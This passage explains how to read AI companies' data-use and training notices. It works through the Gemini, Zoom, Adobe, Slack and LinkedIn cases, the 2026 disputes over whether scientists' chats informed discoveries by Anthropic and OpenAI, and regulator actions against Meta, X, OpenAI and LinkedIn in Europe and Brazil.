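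Because the translator lives in Spain, the GDPR applies and the provider is Google Ireland. Google's legal basis for using chats to improve its models is legitimate interest, and the translator can object through a request in the help centre. Its legal basis for using audio and live recordings is consent.

Google's notice covers prompts, uploads, replies, feedback and chats imported from other companies' chatbots. Its rules on spoken conversations are easy to misread, because Google doesn't use the recordings to improve its services by default but does use the transcripts if activity saving is on. If users later allow Google to use their recordings, that permission also applies to recordings already stored.

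#### Purpose and default

Google uses saved activity to "provide, develop and improve its services (including training generative AI models)". Without the words in brackets, the translator would have to guess what "improve" covers.

The "Keep activity" setting controls this. It is on by default for adults with personal accounts, so Google may train on the contract if the translator does nothing. If the translator turns it off, future chats "won't be used to train our AI models", apart from any sent with feedback. The word "future" matters because Google doesn't extend that promise to chats already saved, so the translator should delete those as well.

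Users who refuse to let Gemini train on their chats lose other features. The anoni.net community found no way to keep a chat history while excluding it from training. ChatGPT had the same restriction until OpenAI removed it in 2024. Turning off the setting that allows training also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and other Workspace apps. For a single sensitive document, a temporary chat is less disruptive.

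#### Storage and reviewers

| Chat | How long Google keeps it | Can the user delete it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved with "Keep activity" on | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely if the user chooses | Yes |
| Temporary, or typed with "Keep activity" off | 72 hours | Not from the activity page, where it doesn't appear |
| Reviewed by a person | Up to three years | No |

During the 72 hours, Google uses the chat to respond, to process feedback and to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years and doesn't distinguish between reasons for the review, so the anoni.net community infers that a chat reviewed for protection may also be kept that long. This reading is sensible, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

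Suppose the translator leaves the setting on, pastes in the contract on 10 January 2027 and deletes the chat the next day. If a reviewer has already seen the chat, Google may keep the reviewed copy until about January 2030. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, but the client's name is still in the contract. Google says only that a "subset" of chats is reviewed, so the translator can't estimate how likely a review is. Google advises users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", and someone with a duty of confidentiality to a client should follow that advice.

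#### Exceptions and conflicting documents

Besides chats sent with feedback, Google makes an exception that is harder to interpret: "Your Gemini settings don't control processing of your chats to create anonymised data". It uses this data to improve its services. On the same page, Google writes that it doesn't improve its AI models with future chats if the setting is off and the user sends no feedback. Google may mean that it counts how many people ask for translations, which involves no training, or that it can train on text it considers anonymous. Since either reading is possible, a careful reader would ask Google instead of assuming the more reassuring one.

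Google describes the Gemini notice as a supplement to its general privacy policy, so the translator needs to read both. Connected apps follow their own policies, and deleting a chat in Gemini doesn't delete what those apps received.

When documents conflict, an organisation's negotiated agreement usually prevails over the public terms. Boise State University told staff and students in *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023) that its own contract superseded Zoom's new terms. Consumers have no such contract, so for them the terms of service normally carry more weight than a help page or blog post, although the FTC can treat a false statement on any of these pages as deceptive. Readers should save a dated copy of the page they rely on. The 72 hours and three years were the same in Google's July 2026 version, but other companies have deleted whole sentences between versions.

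### Permission, purpose and practice

Many public disputes about notices began when readers took one kind of sentence for another. These invented examples show the difference:

| Sentence | What it tells the reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "You grant us a worldwide licence to copy, modify and distribute your content." | What the company may do under copyright law | Whether the company trains on the content |
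| "We use your content to improve our services." | The company's aim | Whether improving includes training, and of which models |
| "We use your content to train generative AI models." | What the company does | Whose content it uses, for how long, and whether users can refuse |

A content licence is permission to use copyrighted material. Users normally own the copyright in what they write or photograph, and an online service can hardly work without copying that material. A photo site makes backup copies, shrinks pictures to fit phone screens, shows them to other people and passes them to a hosting company. Its lawyers therefore ask for rights to reproduce, modify, display and sublicense. Most of these rights cover what the site does every day, even though the list looks alarming.

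The licence may still be broad enough to cover training, so readers can reasonably worry about it, but it doesn't show that any training takes place. In Europe, a copyright licence also doesn't provide a legal ground under the GDPR for training on personal data.

A company can "improve" a service by fixing crashes, training a small spam filter or training a large language model. Readers may mistakenly pass over the word as harmless. A reader who finds only this verb should look for a sentence that explicitly confirms or rules out training.

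What a privacy policy permits can affect users even if the company never does it. In February 2026, a US federal court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect what a criminal defendant had typed into a public AI tool. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) gives one of the court's three reasons: the defendant could not expect confidentiality, because the provider's privacy policy disclosed that it could train on users' chats and pass them to third parties. That reasoning applies whether or not the provider had trained on the chats.

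### Licences that went further than the practice

#### Zoom, 2023

Zoom changed its terms in March 2023. Few people noticed until the technology site Stack Diary wrote about the change on 6 August, according to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback on using calls to train* (2023).

Two clauses in Zoom's terms caused the trouble. According to ISACA's *Lessons Learned from a Controversial Terms of Service Update*, one gave Zoom a "perpetual, worldwide" licence to modify customers' content and create derivative works from it, among many other rights. FunnyMonkey (2023), a privacy blog, pointed out that the permitted purposes included developing machine learning and artificial intelligence. The other clause let Zoom train on "service generated data" without asking. That category did not include audio, video or chat messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom clarifies its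 AI data collection practices* (2023). But many readers combined the two clauses and concluded that Zoom was training on their calls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that people who used Zoom for therapy and legal work were especially worried.

Zoom replied on 7 August that it had wanted to be sure of its rights when providing services such as meeting recordings. It added a statement to the terms that it did not train on audio, video or chat without consent. The next day its chief executive, Eric Yuan, promised never to train on them without customers' "explicit consent", according to Mondaq's *Zoom's Updated Terms of Service Signal Change in AI Data Usage Practices*. On 11 August Zoom (2023) removed the exception for consent and stated that it did not train its own or other companies' AI models on customers' content, including shared screens, attachments and poll results.

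The alarm over Zoom's terms was fair because they allowed training on calls, though nobody showed that Zoom had secretly done so. FunnyMonkey argued that a blog post shows a company's intention but doesn't change what customers have signed. The promise of consent also left a gap, because the person who sets up a meeting controls its settings. A therapist could therefore have agreed on behalf of a patient.

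#### Adobe, 2024

In June 2024 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, required users to accept updated terms before they could continue working. The terms gave Adobe a broad licence to users' content and allowed it to access that content by automated and manual methods and analyse it with "techniques such as machine learning" to improve its products. Designers and photographers concluded that Adobe would train Firefly, its image generator, on their work, including confidential work for clients.

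Adobe replied that it trained Firefly on licensed pictures, such as those in its Adobe Stock library, and on pictures whose copyright had expired. On 18 June it published new terms promising not to train generative AI on customers' content unless they submitted it to Adobe Stock.

The public had misread "machine learning" as "generative AI", but the rest of the complaint had merit. Adobe analysed files stored in its cloud to improve features unless users switched this off, and its staff could look at some of them, for example after software had flagged suspected illegal material. A designer bound by a confidentiality agreement had to accept the clause just to open a current project, and Adobe's terms didn't yet rule out training generative AI on the designer's files.

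#### WeTransfer, 2025

WeTransfer, a Dutch service for sending large files, published terms in the summer of 2025 due to take effect on 8 August. The terms gave it a perpetual licence to use content for operating, "commercializing" and improving the service or new technologies. This included improving machine-learning models that "enhance our content moderation process", which means finding illegal or harmful files. Film-makers, musicians and illustrators who sent unpublished work through the service thought WeTransfer would train AI on their work or sell it.

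The company answered in July that it did neither, and that it had added the passage in case it later used AI for moderation. It removed the mentions of machine learning and commercialising, and shortened the licence to one for operating, developing and improving the service.

WeTransfer's explanation fits the clause's mention of moderation, but the word "including" made moderation only one example of what the licence covered. A perpetual licence was also odd for a service whose free transfers expire after a few days. Although the creators were wrong about WeTransfer's practice, they correctly understood how much it was asking them to permit.

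### Machine learning that was not a chatbot

#### Slack, 2024

Slack, a workplace messaging service, wrote in its privacy principles: "To develop AI/ML models, our systems analyze Customer Data". This data included messages and files. Organisations could opt out only by e-mail. The text spread widely in May 2024, and many readers took it to mean that Slack was training a chatbot on their private messages.

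Slack answered that the models in question ranked search results and suggested channels and emoji. It used language models from other suppliers for its generative product, Slack AI, and did not train them on customers' messages. Slack then rewrote the page to say that it didn't develop large language models or other generative models with customer data.

The difference is important because a model that predicts which emoji someone will pick is far less likely to repeat a message than one that writes text. Readers couldn't tell which kind Slack meant, because "AI/ML models" covers both. They were right that Slack used customer data unless the organisation e-mailed to opt out, and that individual employees couldn't opt out themselves. The rewritten page corrected the description but kept the e-mail procedure.

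#### Gmail, 2025

In November 2025, posts and articles warned that Google had begun training Gemini on people's e-mails and had opted everyone in. They pointed to a Gmail setting called "smart features", through which users let Google "use your content and activity" for functions such as suggested replies and automatic sorting. The security company Malwarebytes, which had published one of the best-known warnings, later corrected it and explained that the setting wasn't new, but that Google had recently reworded it and displayed it more prominently.

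Google called the reports misleading. It said it had not changed anyone's settings and added, "we do not use your Gmail content for training our Gemini AI model". The public had confused processing an e-mail to provide a feature with using it to train a model. Software has to read a message to suggest a reply or detect spam.

This alarm had less basis than the one about Zoom, because the setting's text didn't mention training. Still, the smart features were on by default in the United States, and a member of The Verge's staff who had turned them off found some of them back on.

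Google's answer also does not fully cover people who use Gemini with their e-mail. Under the October 2026 notice, Google uses information from connected apps for several purposes, "including to provide and improve Gemini Apps". Someone who asks Gemini to summarise an e-mail should therefore check the Gemini notice rather than rely on a statement about Gmail.

### The LinkedIn lawsuit

A LinkedIn subscriber sued the company in California on 21 January 2025 on behalf of Premium customers, alleging that LinkedIn had disclosed their private messages to third parties to train AI models. The complaint cited a training setting that LinkedIn had introduced in 2024 before updating its privacy policy, and a help page where the company said that opting out would not affect training that had already taken place.

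Neither text established that the training data contained private messages. The plaintiff inferred this from the timing of the changes and from wording that didn't clearly rule it out. LinkedIn denied the claim and showed the plaintiff's lawyers evidence that it had not used private messages for training. They withdrew the suit on 30 January, nine days after filing it.

The lawyers said that LinkedIn's late disclosures had left its customers understandably concerned and confused. That criticism still holds after the suit's withdrawal, because LinkedIn began using data in a new way before explaining the change. If it had stated alongside the new setting that private messages were excluded, it might well have prevented the suit. LinkedIn's evidence persuaded opponents who had every reason to look for flaws, but other users saw only that the suit had been withdrawn.

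### Why "Goodbye Meta AI" posts have no effect

In September 2024, hundreds of thousands of people shared a text on Facebook and Instagram that began "Goodbye Meta AI" and denied Meta permission to use their data and photos. Meta said that sharing it did not count as a valid objection.

Users accept Meta's terms when they open an account. They can't change that contract by publishing a post, just as a company can't change one by quietly editing its website.

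In Europe, Meta relies on legitimate interest rather than users' permission, so denying permission in the post changes nothing. Users have to object to the company itself, which a post to friends doesn't do. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a form for the objection, so a clear message to Meta's privacy team might well count.

A public post is itself text that Meta may train on. Submitting the objection form, where Meta offers one, or deleting old posts is more useful than posting.

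### Scientists and their unpublished work

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of scientists asked whether unpublished ideas they had typed into an AI tool had contributed to a discovery by the company that made it. The ideas could have reached the company's model in two ways. A person or an AI agent could have opened the scientists' chats while working on the problem, or the company could have trained the model on those chats beforehand. A company that truthfully denies opening the chats may still have trained on them.

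#### The Copenhagen enzyme team and Anthropic

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this happened "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that about 950 AI agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours.

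Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), he said that the Copenhagen team had often used Claude in this work and had given it important findings, and he suspected that Anthropic's discovery had benefited from them. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported a more cautious version, in which Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

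Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times (2026), which republished *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* from The New York Times. This denial is more complete than many because it covers both training and access.

The denial is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy if it refers to all users. In June 2024, Anthropic could still say that it had never trained its generative models on user-submitted data (quoted in Willison, 2024), but since the 2025 change it has trained on the chats of consumers who leave the switch on. The denial makes more sense if Anthropic meant the Copenhagen team's transcripts or the model that ran the search. Anthropic could settle this by saying which it meant.

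To judge from the policies whether training was possible, an outsider would need to know what kind of account the team used. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude’s policy with new data training choices* (2025) notes that the 2025 change excluded enterprise services. For a personal account, it would also matter when the chats took place, whether the training setting was on, and whether the team gave any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If the team used personal accounts with training on, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to train on their recent chats, but that would not show that it did.

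The similarity of the findings is weak evidence, because researchers searching similar DNA databases for unusual patterns may find the same enzymes independently.

#### Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent almost a year on the equations that describe how fluids move. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the closely related Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

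Buckmaster had put drafts from the whole project into Codex, and asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model had not searched users' data. According to the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster then asked again about training and received no reply. *Your data never left your computer* (2026), a blog post comparing the two sides' statements, quotes him as saying "I do not know whether our data was used" and adding that he was accusing nobody.

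OpenAI's public statement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), did address training. The company wrote that its researchers and agents had accessed no specific user data and had not seen the pair's work before its release. It added that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models.

According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI also said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Both statements can be true, because those two months include the August breakthrough but not the drafts from earlier in the project.

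Scientists can take little reassurance from the word "de-identified" in a notice. Filters that remove names and phone numbers protect the person, but they leave a mathematician's idea for a proof in the text. Data-protection law has the same limit because it protects information about people, and a page of equations contains hardly any.

OpenAI's best evidence is the mathematics. It says the proofs differ significantly, and that even the results differ for a simpler set of equations, where its agents studied a fluid with no outside force and Buckmaster and Alpöge studied a fluid with one. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the approaches appeared to be different. This is strong evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against a smaller influence, such as a model having learned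 from many sessions that one approach was promising.

OpenAI could also have received a hint without any user data. The company acknowledges that it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that once OpenAI knew of the pair's work, it concentrated on the versions of the problem that allow an outside force. OpenAI says it gave every version to separate groups of agents. Whichever account is right, changing a training setting would not have stopped the rumours from reaching OpenAI. Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists may now be enough to make a company spend millions looking for it.

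Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, had run into the same difficulty a month earlier. He had worked for months in ChatGPT on a problem related to one that OpenAI announced it had solved on 1 August. He asked two OpenAI researchers whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could reach them. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he received a one-line reply that this had not happened. After reading OpenAI's September statement, Thom called that reply unjustifiably broad. He had switched training off only on 29 June, which left his earlier chats unprotected. He was also surprised that OpenAI's system had taken the same route as he had, since most researchers favoured another, but he doesn't claim to have proof that it used his chats.

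OpenAI's policies help an outsider only a little with either case. An outsider who knew the account type and settings, including the separate Codex setting, could work out which sessions OpenAI was free to train on. The policies don't show which of those sessions OpenAI selected, or whether training on them changed how the model approaches a proof. If the account was excluded, training on its sessions would have broken a promise, which gives OpenAI a reason not to train on them but isn't evidence that it didn't.

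Any answer would be in OpenAI's records of what went into each training run. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had given its agents. Those would reveal what the agents received during the five days of work, but not what the model had learned before then.

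## How regulators have tested particular notices

A regulator can demand the training records that Buckmaster and Thom could only ask for. Under the GDPR, the regulator can also order a company to rewrite its notice, suspend or ban the use of the data, and impose a fine. The Irish regulator has more often handled training notices by raising its concerns directly with the company and letting it change its plans.

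Ireland matters most because, when a company operates across the EU, the regulator in the country of its main European office takes the lead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on Meta, X, LinkedIn and, since 2024, OpenAI. Regulators elsewhere can object to its draft decisions, and in urgent cases they can impose a ban of up to three months in their own country.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many new AI products through what it calls supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the regulator can influence a product before launch. A company learns the regulator's concerns before it starts using the data, but it doesn't get a ruling on whether its training is lawful.

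### Meta's first notice in Europe

From 22 May 2024, Meta sent users in Europe e-mails and in-app notifications about a privacy policy due to take effect on 26 June. It had sent more than two billion by 10 June, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a post by one of Meta's privacy policy directors. That is roughly five messages per user, based on noyb's figure of about 400 million European users.

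Meta sent many messages, but they were not very clear. According to heise online, Meta defined "AI at Meta" in the e-mail as all its features that use generative AI, together with the models behind them, and mentioned the right to object. noyb (2024) complained that users had to follow the links to find out what Meta planned to do with years of their posts.

Fratta wrote that Meta would train on adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions, but not on private messages between friends and family. noyb read the policy itself as allowing Meta to use almost everything it had collected since 2007, public or not, for an undefined "AI technology". Fratta was describing what Meta planned to do, while noyb was describing what the policy allowed, much as in the disputes over Zoom and Adobe. Meta's own descriptions also differed slightly. heise online quotes Meta as including messages to an AI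 in the training data, while Fratta said only that Meta expected to use such messages in the future.

Meta and noyb also disagreed about the objection form. Fratta said users could reach it in three clicks and had fewer fields to fill in than on rivals' forms. noyb pointed out that users had to log in to see it and had to give personal reasons. Both descriptions can be accurate. Article 21 of the GDPR allows a company to ask for reasons, but Meta had already promised to honour every European objection, so the reasons couldn't change the outcome. Having to write them probably put some people off.

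The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, which is responsible for Meta in Germany, criticised the text of Meta's notice in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). It called Meta "very vague" about what its AI technology was, and noted that Meta referred only briefly to developing and improving its products. The regulator thought the legal ground was still an open question. It also warned that people without an account might be affected, because Meta trained on data from third parties and let people without accounts object only after the fact. It advised users to object before 26 June.

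### The complaints and the pause

On 6 June noyb filed complaints in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. It alleged violations of at least ten GDPR articles, including those on legal grounds, transparency and the right to object. It asked the regulators to use their urgent powers because Meta's new policy would take effect in 20 days and Meta said people couldn't have their data removed later. Norway's regulator had already said it was doubtful that Meta's approach was legal.

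Meta paused its plans on 14 June, 23 days after the first notices. An update to Fratta's post said that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked for the pause on behalf of its European counterparts. Fratta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" and said regulators had known of the plans since March. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the commission welcomed the pause, which followed "intensive engagement", but didn't explain what had been wrong with the plans. Meta also paused its plans in Britain. The British data-protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) that it had passed on users' concerns and asked for the pause.

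noyb claimed that the Irish regulator had first approved the plans and then made a U-turn under pressure from other regulators. The Irish regulator's later account is different: it had identified problems after Meta approached it in March and had told the company about them. Neither side has published the correspondence. On either account, Meta wrote to hundreds of millions of people before it had settled its plans with its main regulator.

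On 9 August, Austria's regulator rejected noyb's request for urgent action, according to *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, noyb's log of the complaint. The regulator reasoned that individuals have no right to demand the urgent procedure and that Meta had already paused its plans. Three weeks later, it passed the complaint to Ireland.

### The second notice

Meta gave the Irish regulator new documents in February 2025, after the European Data Protection Board had issued its opinion on AI models. On 14 April Meta announced that it would start sending notices that week, and training began on 27 May. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) claimed that the Board had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". This was an overstatement, since the Board had not approved any company's training.

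| | Notice of May and June 2024 | Notice of April and May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | E-mail and in-app notification | E-mail and in-app notification |
| Longest time to react | 35 days | 43 days |
| Data | Public posts, photos and captions, and messages to an AI | Adults' public posts and comments, and their interactions with Meta AI |
| Stated purpose | Expanding "AI at Meta" and improving products | Training generative AI models to understand European languages and cultures |
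| Reaching the form | Link in the notice; login required | Link in the notice; form also works inside the apps |
| Giving reasons | Required | Optional |
| Objections Meta would honour | Those filed before training began, for current and future models | All earlier objections, and new ones "at any time" |
| If the user does nothing | Meta trains on the data | Meta trains on the data |

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) credits the regulator's talks with Meta for clearer notices, an easier form and a longer notice period. Meta also told users how to make all their published posts private at once, and updated its filters and measures for removing identifying details. The form now had to work in every European country.

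Some of these improvements were small. Users had only about a week longer than in 2024. The regulator also lists "access to the Objection Form for over a year", but few people would have looked for the form while Meta's plans were on hold. Those who did may have had trouble finding it. After Meta changed its policy on 26 June 2024, Hamburg observed that the policy linked only to a form about data from third-party websites.

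Other changes made a difference. The stated purpose was now training, which a user could understand without following a link, and people who had objected in 2024 didn't have to object again. Users also no longer had to give reasons for objecting, which had been the least useful part of the old form. Meta kept the same default and still relied on legitimate interest as its legal ground.

### Hamburg's objections in 2025

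Hamburg was still not satisfied. Shortly before training began, it opened urgent proceedings and gave Meta until 26 May to respond, as Taylor Wessing reported. It intended to ban training on German users' data for at least three months. At the court hearing in Cologne, it raised several objections that a clearer notice could not have met:

- Meta had not shown that it needed so much data.
- Removing credit card numbers and vehicle registrations should not count fully as a safeguard, because Meta had no need to process those details in the first place.
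- Posts that people can see only after logging in are not really public.
- People who wrote old posts could not have foreseen the training. The platform had stored their posts for communication, not for building a separate model.
- Someone who appears in another person's photo but has no account gains nothing from an objection form for account holders.

Taylor Wessing calls the objection about safeguards "rather dogmatic", and removing a card number protects the cardholder whether or not Meta needed it. The point about logging in could have mattered more, since much of Meta's case depended on the posts being public. Hamburg later dropped its proceedings, so no regulator has ruled on these points.

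### What the Irish regulator did next

Some commentators took the Irish statement of May 2025 as approval. heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* reported that the regulator had confirmed Meta's actions were legal. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, from a US law and economics centre, said more cautiously that the statement implied the regulator did not object. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the regulator "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data.

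The regulator had told Meta to report on how well its safeguards were working, and in May 2025 it expected the report that October. According to the annual report, Meta now has to submit its report only after completing a training run with European data. The change makes some sense, because no one can fully judge the filters until Meta has used them. But the deadline now depends on Meta's schedule. The annual report's wording also implies that Meta had not yet finished such a run.

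Ireland's regulator eventually ruled on at least one of noyb's complaints. It sent noyb a preliminary draft in April 2025 and its decision on 16 March 2026, more than 21 months after the complaint. noyb lists the case as "Lost" without giving reasons. The complaint concerned Meta's 2024 plan, which the company had paused before any training took place, so the loss doesn't necessarily mean the regulator found the 2025 training lawful. The annual report mentions no formal inquiry into Meta's training.

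### Brazil's suspension

Meta's new policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024, the date Meta had planned for Europe. Six days later, Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part on AI training and ordered Meta to stop using personal data for that purpose. It threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta did not comply. The ANPD could act alone because Brazil has its own data-protection law and no lead regulator abroad.

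The ANPD gave four preliminary reasons. Meta relied on legitimate interest even though its users' posts could contain sensitive data. It had not told people clearly enough about the change or its consequences. Users faced too many obstacles to objecting. Meta could also train on children's and teenagers' data without adequate safeguards.

Meta said its approach complied with Brazilian law and called the decision a setback for innovation. In July it switched off some of its generative AI features in the country. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after accepting a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by e-mail and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form to users and non-users, and wait 30 days after sending the notices before it started training. It could not train on the data of under-18s until the ANPD reached a final decision.

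Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, obtained much the same concessions as Ireland's in about two months instead of eleven, and the conditions were public. It also insisted on a form for non-users, which Hamburg's criticism suggests Europe badly needed. It accepted training by default for adults, although it had originally questioned the legal ground.

### OpenAI and the Italian fine

Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI had trained its models on large amounts of personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed users or the other people whose data it had collected, had no apparent legal ground for the training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

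In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data for training and base that training on consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with users. It also had to let users and non-users object. OpenAI expanded its privacy policy, linked to it from the sign-up and welcome pages, and opened an objection form to everyone in Europe. It asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT was available again on 28 April.

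On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal ground and had failed to inform users properly. Its order also covered OpenAI's failure to notify it of a data breach in March 2023, when some users could see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI was required to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

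The Court of Rome annulled the whole order, including the campaign, on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had no office in the EU when the investigation began, so any national regulator could act against it. According to Rijo in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court held that the Garante lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante adopted its order that November.

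ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum thought the fine might be disproportionate but found the violations hard to dispute. The ruling gives companies under investigation a reason to open an office elsewhere in the EU, since doing so could let them escape a national regulator. The new lead regulator can still investigate, but it has to take over a case that another regulator built.

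OpenAI's notice and objection form had changed within a month of the 2023 order, while the later fine and campaign came to nothing.

### X's default for Grok

X told its users less than Meta had. In July 2024 people noticed a setting, already switched on, that allowed X to train Grok on their posts and their conversations with the chatbot. The Irish High Court heard that X had started using Europeans' public posts on 7 May but began offering the opt-out only on 16 July, and at first not to everyone. For at least ten weeks, users had no way to refuse, even if they checked their settings.

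The Irish regulator went to court on 6 August, 21 days after the opt-out appeared. It used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an urgent court order to suspend or ban the use of personal data. It had never used this power before, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*. X called the order the regulator sought overbroad and said it had been singled out.

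Two days later X agreed to suspend training Grok on the public posts it had collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August. It made the commitment permanent on 4 September, and the regulator ended the court case. The commitment protected everyone whose posts X had collected in that period, including people who had never heard of the setting. But it covered less than three months of collection and did not require X to ask for consent before training on other posts.

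The regulator opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It is examining whether the training was lawful, whether X used the posts for a purpose compatible with the original one, and whether X was transparent. According to its annual report, it was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

### LinkedIn's two attempts

In 2024, before updating its privacy policy, LinkedIn added a setting called "Data for Generative AI Improvement" and switched it on by default. It trained on data from Britain but not from the EU. The setting became widely known on 18 September. The British regulator issued no order, but two days later it welcomed LinkedIn's confirmation that the company had suspended training on British users' data.

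In March 2025 LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it wanted to start training on its EU members' data in early November. The commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) lists the resulting changes. LinkedIn improved its notices and offered a switch in the settings and an objection form. It also reduced the kinds of data it would use and how far back it would go. It strengthened its measures to exclude under-18s and added filters for potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, such as content about trade unions.

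LinkedIn started training on 3 November 2025, in Britain as well as the EU, and had to report within five months on how its safeguards were working. The regulator said it saw no need for further action "at present", but stressed that it had not approved the training. Meta had also resumed training in Britain after changing its approach to meet the regulator's demands, according to ITPro's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data*.

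LinkedIn held talks with the regulator for eight months before its European launch, and its members didn't get two successive deadlines, as Meta's users did in 2024 and 2025. But outsiders can't judge how much the regulator achieved, because they don't know exactly which data LinkedIn first proposed to use or how many years of posts it gave up.

### How the remedies compare

The intervals in the table start from different events because the companies informed people in different ways. OpenAI's interval starts on the day ChatGPT launched, X's on the day the opt-out appeared, and LinkedIn's British interval on the day the setting became widely known.

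| Case | Time from notice to intervention | Had training begun? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, EU, 2024 | 23 days | No | Pause of eleven months, then a clearer notice and an easier form |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | 6 days after the policy took effect | The policy already allowed it | Suspension with the threat of daily fines, lifted after 59 days on conditions |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | 4 months | Yes | Temporary ban, then a fuller notice and an objection form; later fine and campaign annulled |
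| X, EU, 2024 | 21 days | Yes, for about three months | Undertaking not to train on posts collected from May to August; inquiry opened in 2025 |
| LinkedIn, Britain, 2024 | 2 days | Yes | Suspension without an order |
| LinkedIn, EU, 2025 | Regulator consulted before the notice | No | Less data, more filters, a clearer notice and an opt-out |

None of these interventions has left a company with a fine to pay, and none has made a company ask adults for opt-in consent. Acting early mattered more than formal powers, because before training began the regulator could still influence which data went into the model. X had already been using the posts for months, and an undertaking could not reverse that.

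### Better notices, or more work for users?

noyb argued in May 2025 that some regulators had become little more than messengers for Meta. They told people to opt out, and so shifted responsibility from the company to its users, without saying whether the training was legal. Official advice from the time supports this description. Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (2025), a page on Iceland's government portal, warned that people who wanted to object "must act quickly". The Irish regulator reminded everyone to review their privacy settings regularly.

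Such advice helps the people who read it, and users would be worse off if a regulator said nothing until it had finished investigating. But advice can't replace a decision. An objection covers only one user's account, so protecting everyone would take a ruling that the training is unlawful.

noyb also argued that Meta could learn Europe's languages if only 10% of its users opted in. Even the 7% support in noyb's German poll would amount to 28 million people among 400 million users, so the lower figure doesn't defeat the argument about quantity.

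The best argument for the regulators' approach is its speed. The Irish regulator took more than 21 months to decide noyb's complaint, whereas its talks with LinkedIn produced changes in about eight. Supervision has also improved notices in cases that didn't involve an opt-out. In 2025 OpenAI rewrote the introductory screens for ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users, after the Irish regulator asked for clearer information. The shopping site Etsy added retention periods for its support chatbot to its privacy policy.

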